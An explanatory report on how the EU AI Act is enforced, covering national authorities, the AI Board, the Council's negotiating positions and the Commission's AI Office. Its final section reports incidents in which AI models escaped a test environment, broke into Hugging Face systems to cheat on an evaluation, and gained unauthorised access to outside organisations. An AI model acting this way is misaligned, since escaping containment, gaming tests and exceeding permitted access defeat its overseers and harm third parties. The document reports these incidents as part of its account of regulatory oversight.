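# The Council of the EU and the enforcement of the AI Act: national authorities, the AI Board and the AI Office

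## Who enforces the AI Act, and how do member states agree a position on it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Each of the 27 member states designates its own authorities to enforce it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office, which is not an independent agency. Under the Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

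The people who negotiated the AI Act disagreed about which decisions national authorities should take and which a central EU body should take, and the question came up again when the EU amended the Act in 2025 and 2026. A national authority has inspectors in the country and works in the language of the people who complain to it. A central body can gather scarce technical staff in one place and give companies one interpretation of the law instead of 27. Member states took part in the debate through the Council of the European Union (the Council), where ministers from the 27 governments amend and adopt EU laws together with the directly elected European Parliament.

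### Models and systems

The division of powers depends on the technical distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working product or service. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the Act's full definition, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. It needs further parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it as a product. The same model can power a chatbot when connected to a chat window, or a recruitment tool when connected to a company's job applications.

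Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on how it is used, and each use affects particular people in a particular place. But a flaw in a general-purpose model can appear in every product that contains the model, in all 27 countries at once, and it would make little sense for 27 authorities to investigate the same developer over it. The Act therefore gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so no national authority may supervise them in its place. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redrew the main exceptions, which are systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

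This split is harder to apply in an investigation than to define. An authority investigating a biased recruitment tool may trace the bias to a model that another company developed, but the authority's powers cover only the tool. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight, complicate the split further and could delay intervention.

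### A national case, step by step

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for employers among high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the requirements for such tools to 2 December 2027. Suppose that in 2028, after they take effect, a company sells this software in twelve member states, and rejected applicants in the Netherlands complain that it marks down people who took parental leave.

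The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products and AI systems on the market and can order companies to correct, restrict or withdraw them. Under *Article 79* of the Act, the authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the requirements that apply to the system, not only the one that prompted the complaint. Because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect such rights.

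If the Dutch authority finds a breach, it orders the company to fix the software, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. Because the software is also on sale in eleven other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states of its findings and the order. The company has to correct the product everywhere in the EU.

If the company does not comply, the Dutch authority must impose provisional measures, such as banning the system from the Dutch market. It notifies the Commission and the other member states again in more detail, explaining where the system came from, what is wrong with it, how long the measures will last and what the company has argued in its defence. The other authorities and the Commission have three months from this notification to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright.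 If nobody objects, the Dutch measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must take appropriate action against the system without undue delay.

If there is an objection to the Dutch ban, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, evaluates the ban and decides whether it was justified, under *Article 81* (European Commission edition). It has six months from the Dutch notification, or 60 days for a banned practice, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it only about half that time. If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state has to restrict the software. Otherwise, the Netherlands must lift the ban.

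A single national authority can start a process that takes a product off the market across the EU, and Article 79 does not reserve that step for the country where the company has its headquarters. But the Commission has the final say in a dispute between states, as it would have under the 2021 proposal. The disagreement over enforcement was about who investigates and who takes the first decision, not whether Brussels should have any role in AI systems.

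### Why product-safety law works this way

The EU borrowed this procedure from its rules on goods. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Act's main legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market. A product that meets the common rules can go on sale in every member state, so the objection period serves two purposes. It lets a government stop a dangerous product that arrives from elsewhere, and it lets other member states contest a ban that only protects a local competitor.

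Providers of high-risk systems assess their own products before sale, in some cases with an outside assessor, and public authorities enforce the rules once the products are on the market. Member states already had authorities for much of this work. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to governments, set out how the proposal would reuse them. The body responsible for a regulated product would also check the AI in it, and financial supervisors would cover banks. For police and border systems, governments could choose between the data protection authority and the body that already supervised the police or immigration service concerned. The Commission said it wanted to avoid duplication, but this arrangement involves a large number of authorities, even within one country.

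With 27 member states applying the same rules, national authorities may interpret a requirement differently, so a company could pass in one country and fail in another. Authorities may also differ in funding, staff and willingness to enforce. The objection procedure helps only when an authority has acted and someone disputes the result, so it offers no remedy when an authority never opens a case.

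Some states were slow even to name their authorities. The Act required every government to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside assessors, by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of those designations, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline and planned to split market surveillance among several bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reports that several governments gave their data protection authorities powers under the Act. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026, their reasons included missing technical standards and the delay in getting national authorities in place. That is fairly strong evidence of a capacity problem, since the governments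 responsible for the delay agreed to the statement.

### How the Council reaches a position

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Council and the Parliament each amend the proposal before they agree on a common text. Inside the Council, the presidency chairs the meetings and writes the compromise drafts. It passes from one member state to another every six months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which the Slovenian presidency circulated that November, is an early compromise draft of the AI Act.

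Drafts go to a working party of national officials, which for the AI Act was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. Its members debate the text article by article and also comment in writing, in tables with columns for the proposal, redrafting and remarks. Governments used the same method for the later amendments. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects the comments of 21 governments on the presidency's second compromise text. Such papers are the best evidence of what individual governments wanted, but they are not Council positions. Neither is a presidency draft, which may contain ideas that most governments later reject.

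The Antici Group on Simplification, rather than the telecommunications working party, prepared the 2025–2026 amendments in the Council. The Antici Group ordinarily consists of close aides to the member states' ambassadors, and its simplification formation handles packages meant to cut regulatory burdens in many fields. Governments therefore discussed who should supervise AI as part of a wider effort to make EU rules cheaper to follow.

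A text moves from the working level to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers. Coreper settles the points it can and may agree a negotiating mandate without waiting for a ministerial meeting. For the AI Act, ministers adopted the Council's position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022.

The Council decides by qualified majority. At least 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law even if they have more than 35 per cent of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Ministers need unanimity to adopt amendments that the Commission opposes, which gives the Commission some leverage in negotiations about its own powers. In practice,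 presidencies seek much wider agreement than the rules require, and the 2022 general approach passed unanimously.

The presidency then negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf in trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The mandate can change during these talks. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to Coreper dated 25 September, the Spanish presidency asked the ambassadors for "flexibilities" before the next trilogue on 2 and 3 October. Negotiators had held ten technical meetings with the Parliament since the July trilogue, and the presidency had consulted the working party between 12 and 20 September. One of the flexibilities was to drop an exemption for very small firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The presidency reasoned that the harm to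 an applicant does not depend on the size of the company.

The same note contains a long table that lists the three institutions' positions side by side, with a draft agreement in the last column. Green rows had provisional agreement, and yellow rows awaited a final check by the Parliament. Red rows marked points that negotiators had put off because they depended on larger political choices, including those on governance and general-purpose models. Two and a half years after the Commission's proposal, the institutions had still not agreed on who would enforce the law.

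A trilogue deal becomes law only after formal votes in the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament voted on the 2026 amendments on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, leaving enforcement largely to national authorities. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, presented the governance chapter to the telecommunications working party on 26 October that year. Each member state would name one national supervisory authority to coordinate the work at home, act as the single contact point for the Commission and represent the country at EU level. This authority would also serve as both market surveillance authority and notifying authority, unless the government had organisational or administrative reasons to appoint more than one body. Governments would have to give their authorities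 enough money and staff, and report to the Commission on this every year.

Market surveillance authorities would be able to demand the data a developer had used to train and test a system, and even its source code if they gave reasons and needed it to assess compliance. Member states would write the rules on penalties, with fines capped at €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The procedure for dangerous systems was largely the same as in the final Act, but the Commission would have nine months to rule on a disputed measure, and there would be no faster track for banned practices.

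At EU level, the proposal provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board made up of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Commission would chair the Board, prepare its meetings and run its secretariat. According to Gross, the Board would share expertise, promote uniform practice and issue opinions and recommendations. It would have no power to investigate a company or overrule a national authority. The Council later changed who chairs the Board, among other things. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, today's Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote.

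The proposal did not include an AI Office. It also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later in the negotiations, so the Commission had no class of technology to supervise on its own. For technical advice, Gross pointed to an expert group that the proposal did not mention but the Commission intended to set up once the law was in place.

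## What did the Council want from national authorities and the AI Board?

In its 2022 negotiating position, the Council accepted the Commission's proposal that national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems. But it would have taken the chair of the AI Board, which was to coordinate those authorities, away from the Commission. It also would have removed the requirement for each country to have a single lead authority.

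When France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, the Slovenian presidency had revised only the first seven articles and three annexes. The French presidency redrafted Articles 8 to 85, which include all the provisions on governance, and presented the first complete compromise on 17 June. The Czech presidency began with a debate on policy options on 5 July and used the results in a second draft. Governments discussed a third draft in September and commented on it in writing, and the Council circulated a fourth on 19 October. After two more rounds in the working party, the ambassadors in Coreper unanimously approved a final version on 18 November. Ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December.

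### Who controls the Board

The ambassadors wrote in the cover note to the general approach (Council document 14954/22) that an aim of their changes was "greater autonomy" for the Board. Most of those changes survived negotiations with the Parliament and are now in Articles 65 and 66 of the Act.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Heads of national supervisory authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | One representative per member state | As in 2022 |
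| Chair | The Commission | A member state's representative | As in 2022 |
| Vote on rules of procedure | Simple majority, with the Commission's consent | Two-thirds of member states' representatives | As in 2022 |
| Commission's role | Chairs, convenes meetings, prepares the agenda and provides support | Attends without a vote, convenes meetings at the chair's request, prepares the agenda and provides support | The AI Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat |
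| Observers | By invitation | The EDPS, and others by invitation | As in 2022 |
| Standing subgroups | None required | Market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities, stakeholders | Market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities |
| Main tasks | Share expertise, promote uniform practice, issue opinions | Also advise on the Commission's detailed rules and support cross-border investigations | Also advise on general-purpose models |

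"Autonomy" meant autonomy from the Commission. Under the proposal, the Board would have needed the Commission's consent even for its own rules of procedure. Under the general approach, 18 of the 27 representatives could adopt those rules without that consent, and the rules would cover voting, the selection of the chair and the chair's term. The Board could also issue opinions on its own initiative. But the Commission would still prepare the agenda and supply the administrative and analytical staff, which would give it a good deal of influence over a group of national officials who meet a few times a year.

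The Board did not become independent of governments, as each government chooses its representative for three years, renewable once. The Commission had reserved the seats for the heads of regulators, but the Council's text lets a government send a ministry official if they have the relevant powers at home. The EDPS, the only member of the proposed Board that no national government appoints, became an observer without a vote.

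The Board's opinions and recommendations are not binding. The Commission may write guidelines that depart from the Board's advice, and a national authority may interpret a requirement differently from its counterparts in the other 26 member states. Even when the Board supports a cross-border investigation, the market surveillance authorities concerned have to agree first. The Council did give the Board one power over the Commission, which would have had to issue guidelines whenever the Board or the member states requested them. The final Act instead lists the guidelines the Commission must write and lets member states or the AI Office ask for updates.

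Governments relied on the procedure for adopting detailed rules to give them real control over the Commission. They preferred implementing acts, which the Commission has to put to a committee of national officials, to delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself and the Council or the Parliament can only veto. The ambassadors also rewrote Article 41 to limit the Commission's discretion in setting common technical specifications. In a note of 28 November 2023 preparing for the last trilogue, the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that it intended to insist on implementing acts because they involve member states more closely. But it expected to make some concessions to the Parliament, and asked in which of six disputed cases governments could accept delegated acts.

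### Several authorities instead of one

The Council of the EU dropped the Commission's proposal for a lead authority in each country. Article 59 of its general approach required at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, and let governments divide the tasks among several bodies according to their "organisational needs".

This change was smaller than it appears, because the proposal already allowed exceptions and left banks to financial supervisors. Still, a government no longer needed a reason to split the work, and no authority had a legal duty to lead it. The Council made each country's representative on the Board responsible for coordination. The government had to give that representative the power to promote consistency among the national authorities and collect information from them. The representative may have no power to instruct a central bank or a data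 protection authority, both of which are independent by law.

Governments also relaxed the requirements on the authorities. The Commission had proposed that each authority have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety risks. In the general approach, governments asked for "well qualified human resources" without listing any expertise. They would report on resources one year after the Act's entry into force and then ahead of its periodic reviews, instead of every year. The final Act restored the list of expertise, added data protection and cybersecurity, and requires a report every two years.

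Governments asked for central support, but did not accept more central supervision in return for looser requirements. The Commission would have to designate one or more EU testing facilities to give independent technical advice to the Board and market surveillance authorities. It would also have to set up a central pool of independent experts to help with enforcement. This was a reasonable answer to the shortage of specialists, because 27 countries can share a laboratory and still make their own decisions about individual products. It does less for a country whose authority lacks the staff to open a case and ask for help.

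The Parliament wanted a single supervisory authority in each country, so the issue returned in the trilogues. In its note of 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that it would defend the freedom to appoint several authorities. It also asked whether each government could agree to name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for coordinating enforcement across the EU. The general approach had made a central contact point optional and limited it to communication with companies.

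The same Council document contains the presidency's plan for a central AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. The presidency presented the Office as an addition to national enforcement. It proposed to keep the Board's composition as in the general approach but extend its tasks. The Board would do more to coordinate regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, and would give the Commission opinions on expert warnings about general-purpose models. The presidency described national market surveillance as "well-functioning", a judgement about the system for ordinary goods, because no country had yet enforced the AI Act.

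Article 70 of the final Act follows the presidency's compromise. Each member state may have as many authorities as it likes, but one of its market surveillance authorities must be the single point of contact, and the Commission publishes the list of these contacts. This gives the Commission and other countries one body to contact, but the article does not give that body power over the other national authorities. Article 70 also requires authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", whereas the Council had asked only for objectivity and impartiality.

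### The case for sectoral regulators, and the case against

A medicines agency knows how to judge clinical evidence, and a financial supervisor has inspectors inside banks and the right to see their records. If these bodies also check the AI in the products they regulate, a manufacturer deals with one regulator that understands the product. A new AI agency would have to learn medicine and banking, and would compete with them for the same few specialists. Small countries in particular have reason to avoid creating another agency.

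The European Parliament's research service reports that several business organisations wrote to the Council and the Parliament in March 2026 because they were worried about overlapping and conflicting obligations. They asked for the AI requirements for products already covered by EU safety law to be set out in sectoral laws rather than in the AI Act.

But the overlap remains even when existing regulators enforce the Act. The Board and the EU's coordination group for medical devices have had to publish joint answers to common questions about how the AI Act and the medical device rules apply to the same product. Finance has a similar problem. The Act makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their services. In February 2026, Ireland told the other governments that the Act needed its own definition of a financial institution, which would help determine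 which regulator is in charge of a given company.

Other uses have no obvious regulator. Software that sorts job applications could fall to a labour inspectorate, a data protection authority or a consumer agency, and each would probably look at it differently. The general approach introduced a right for anyone to complain about a breach to "the relevant market surveillance authority", but that right is hard to use if people can't tell which authority is relevant. Dividing the work also spreads the few technical experts thinly, so a country with ten responsible authorities may have only one AI specialist in each.

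Ireland and Italy chose very different arrangements. In September 2025 Ireland named 15 competent authorities, including its central bank and its regulators for data protection, medicines and workplace safety. It then set up a new body, the AI Office, to coordinate them. This body is easily confused with the Commission's AI Office. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointments in August. Ireland has kept the Council's sectoral model and added much of the coordination that the Commission originally wanted from a lead authority.

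Italy gave the main functions to two government agencies. Under a law of September 2025, the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority, and the National Cybersecurity Agency is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. Financial supervisors still oversee their own sector. Companies outside finance therefore have a clearer idea of which agency to contact. But both agencies are under the prime minister's supervision, which makes it harder to show that they meet the Act's independence requirement. The cybersecurity agency also has to acquire expertise in fields such as recruitment and education.

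### Late designations

Governments had insisted on the freedom to organise enforcement themselves, but most missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for doing so. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified a single point of contact, according to the Parliament's research service. This count is an incomplete measure, because a government may have chosen its authorities but still be waiting for its parliament to pass the necessary law. Businesses and public bodies nevertheless told the Commission in consultations that the delays were among the main obstacles to applying the Act.

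The position had improved somewhat by the autumn, though it is difficult to say by how much. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary for companies, describes the Commission's list of national contacts as of 7 September. Several countries still had no designated authority and a larger number were waiting for final approval, but the commentary gives no totals. The Commission's account of the Board meeting on 18 November also suggests that the appointments were incomplete. More than 15 months after the deadline, governments were still exchanging experience on appointing market surveillance authorities.

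In written comments on the Digital Omnibus, which governments submitted by 26 February 2026, Ireland asked for "further consideration" of a German request. According to Ireland, Germany had suggested either a later deadline for settling national supervisory structures or a standstill period before infringement proceedings. In such proceedings, the Commission takes a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the Court can eventually impose fines.

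A later deadline would have made the delay lawful after the fact, while a standstill would have left governments in breach but temporarily safe from legal action. Ireland gave its support although it had already named its own authorities. A government can fairly argue that a court case does not help it pass a law or hire inspectors any faster. But infringement proceedings are the main way to make a government act when it has no authority in place, and the Board cannot replace them with a recommendation.

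Delays in setting up national authorities began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Act's transparency duties took effect. Companies now have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. National authorities handle most complaints about these duties, so people in a country without an authority may have nowhere to complain.

### What the Board does

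The Board first met on 10 September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). It had met ten times by the end of November 2026, including four times in each of the last two years. The minutes of the third meeting (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025) list every member state except Romania as a participant, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That meeting opened with a discussion of how governments planned to set up their national authorities, about four months before the deadline for doing so.

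Much of the Board's visible output is guidance and assessments. The European Commission lists documents on technical standards, which a Board subgroup prepared, alongside the answers on medical devices. The Board and the Commission have also assessed two voluntary codes of practice, one for general-purpose models in August 2025 and one on marking and labelling AI-generated content in July 2026. These assessments matter to companies because they confirm that following a code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

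Governments contributed to the labelling code well before they assessed it. At the seventh meeting, on 20 March 2026, the drafters presented a second version that included contributions member states had sent through the Board. The European Commission (2026) also reports that Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, briefed the Board on the Digital Omnibus a week after governments had agreed their negotiating mandate. In practice, little separates the Board from the Council, since governments advise on how to apply the Act through the Board and amend it through the Council.

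The ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, dealt more with enforcement. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), the Commission reported on its enforcement work, the new capabilities of the most advanced AI and recent incidents. Members discussed cooperation in market surveillance and the bodies that assess products before sale. They also considered a scheme to temporarily second staff from market surveillance authorities to the EDPS, which would share expertise without changing any authority's powers. Moldova attended as an observer for the first time.

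The Council wanted the Board to have a permanent subgroup for companies, civil society and researchers. The final Act instead created a separate Advisory Forum, which advises both the Board and the Commission and whose members the Commission appoints. The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, as the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* notes, and its co-chair addressed the Board two days later.

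At that tenth meeting, the Board endorsed new rules of procedure. Poland chaired the Board in March 2025 and Ireland in November 2026, each during its six-month presidency of the Council. Under the new rules, the Board will elect its chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Governments could make this change without amending the Act because the Council's 2022 text had left the chair's selection and term to the Board. The first meeting under the new rules is due in early March 2027.

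## How did the AI Office come to supervise general-purpose AI models?

The AI Office came out of the 2023 negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament. The Parliament wanted binding rules for the most capable models and an independent office to monitor them. Governments agreed to the rules and to a central supervisor, but the one they accepted was part of the Commission and had powers over developers that the Parliament had not proposed for its independent office.

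### Two positions on general-purpose AI

The Council adopted its 2022 position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position covered general-purpose AI systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Under Article 4b, the Commission would adopt implementing acts adapting the high-risk requirements to these systems within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. National market surveillance authorities would remain responsible for enforcement.

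The Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, and the three institutions held their first trilogue immediately afterwards, according to a Council of the European Union note from that September. Article 28b of the Parliament's text placed duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Before release, a developer would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in doing so. It would also have to test the model, document it for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. The text set out these duties directly, so they did not depend on later Commission acts.

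Article 56 of the same text created the AI Office as an independent EU body with legal personality, based in Brussels. National supervisory authorities would each have one vote on its management board, while the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and two EU agencies would have seats without votes. The Office would coordinate joint investigations and mediate disputes between authorities. It would also hold regular talks with foundation model developers about their compliance and keep a record of large training runs.

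The Parliament's Office could not fine a developer or take a model off the market. Those decisions stayed with national authorities, so the Office was closer to a well-staffed AI Board than to a regulator.

### The Spanish presidency's plan

In a note to the member states' ambassadors in Coreper dated 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed merging the Council's and the Parliament's positions. It said the two institutions had regulated different parts of the value chain for much the same reasons. Its proposed text applied to "general-purpose AI models" and contained, in the presidency's words, "only very limited obligations".

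All developers would have to evaluate their models, keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole, would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A second threshold, for reach, was 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

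The presidency argued for an AI Office on the grounds that enforcing these rules, if governments accepted them, would require "a new more centralised system of oversight" alongside national supervision of AI systems. It also saw a diplomatic benefit, since the Office would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models and could become an international reference point.

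The governance annex gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models and required it to entrust the work to the Office. It also preserved the Commission's right to organise its own departments. The drafters wrote "Commission/AI Office" in square brackets in most of the articles on powers, because negotiators had not yet decided which name would appear in the law. One recital already referred to a Commission decision establishing the Office, with the date left blank.

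The presidency's only stated reason for hosting the Office in the Commission was that this would make the most effective use of resources. It did not compare the cost with that of an agency. It then asked the delegations whether they could accept the rules on models and whether they were open to the new governance structure. The second question made little sense if they could not accept the rules.

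### The French, German and Italian paper

France, Germany and Italy had given roughly that answer earlier in November. In a joint paper, the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, although the EU could introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

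The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology, so the law should regulate uses. They also wanted European developers to be able to compete with much larger American ones. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned against strict rules. The main objection to this approach is that a company building a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect or repair the model. If the law regulates only uses, smaller companies become responsible for faults that only the developer can fix.

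The paper threatened both the rules and the presidency's plan for the Office, because the presidency's argument for central enforcement depended on binding rules. The paper allowed for a governance body that would help write guidelines and check model cards, but such a body would need no investigators and no power to fine.

France, Germany and Italy together have almost half of the EU's population. They needed only one more government to form a blocking minority, so the presidency could hardly ignore them. In its compromise text, the presidency relied heavily on codes of practice as a way for developers to show compliance, and it called for a recital on model cards in a footnote. It also proposed delaying any fines. But the duties remained binding, and a developer that did not sign a code would have to prove compliance in another way.

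### The December deal and the Commission's decision

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, the third day of the final trilogue. It kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models with systemic risk, and established the AI Office within the Commission to enforce them. It also lowered the computing threshold for the stricter rules to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the presidency's figure, so that they covered more models. On this point, the deal was further from the three governments' original position than the presidency's proposal had been.

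Coreper approved the final text unanimously on 2 February 2024. France held out longest, and none of the three voted against it.

The Commission had already adopted a decision on 24 January 2024 establishing the Office within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, its department for digital policy. The decision took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the AI Act entered into force. Under the decision, the Office would not affect the powers of national authorities over AI systems.

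### Why not an independent agency?

Whatever its size, an agency has to pay for a director, a management board, a personnel department and a building. A Commission office shares these costs with the rest of the institution. In its draft, the presidency also expected the Office to draw on teams enforcing other EU digital laws and on the EU's supercomputing programme. But the Commission can move the Office's staff to other priorities, whereas an agency has its own budget and can point publicly to a shortfall.

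Giving the job to the Commission was clearly faster than setting up a new agency. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which is an agency, in July 2021. The authority began work in July 2025 and is due to start supervising financial companies directly in 2028. The AI Office was able to organise the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025, when a new agency would probably still have been recruiting staff.

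The difference in expertise is smaller than it might seem, because both kinds of body recruit under EU staff rules and neither can match the salaries that AI companies pay. An agency might attract specialists who want to work for a single-purpose technical organisation, but it would have to build its knowledge of EU enforcement from nothing.

Independence is the best argument for an agency. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September 2026 whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. An agency director would find it easier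 to open a case at a politically awkward moment. But the Parliament's version of the agency would have brought in national politics, because regulators from 27 countries, some of which have AI companies to protect, would have held all the votes.

There was also a legal obstacle to giving the job to a separate body, because since 1958 the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion lawmakers can delegate to such bodies. Deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk and how large a fine should be requires a great deal of discretion, and the Commission has long made similar judgements in competition cases. Governments therefore got a stronger but less independent enforcer. This arrangement may change, as the Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the Office needs more powers and resources.

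### From an alert to a fine

The final Act closely follows the enforcement procedure in the presidency's annex. A case can begin with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel may issue an alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The panel has up to 60 members, with at least one from each member state, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers in response to an alert. It can also open a case without an alert.

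The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, but must justify the need.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It must consult the Board first, but the Board has no veto. The Commission may appoint outside experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means. The final Act also lets it require access to source code, which the presidency's draft did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules on access, experts and fine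 proceedings, which entered into force on 10 August 2026.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The November 2023 draft allowed this last measure only after such an evaluation, but the final Act lists it separately without repeating the condition. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

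Companies that ignore these requests, or that break the rules intentionally or through negligence, face fines under Article 101. The presidency had left the percentage blank. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum is now 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company sees the Commission's preliminary findings and can reply before any decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

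National authorities cannot take these steps themselves, but they can ask the Commission to act if their work requires it. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The regulation that established the scientific panel also lets authorities call on the panel through the Office.

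### The powers in use since August 2026

The duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten months.

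The gap became embarrassing in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

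The Commission sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The paper describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other developers' models.

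Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that does not answer receives a second request and then risks a fine.

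OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of information requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her October speeches, but in November a Commission spokesperson described further questions to both, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

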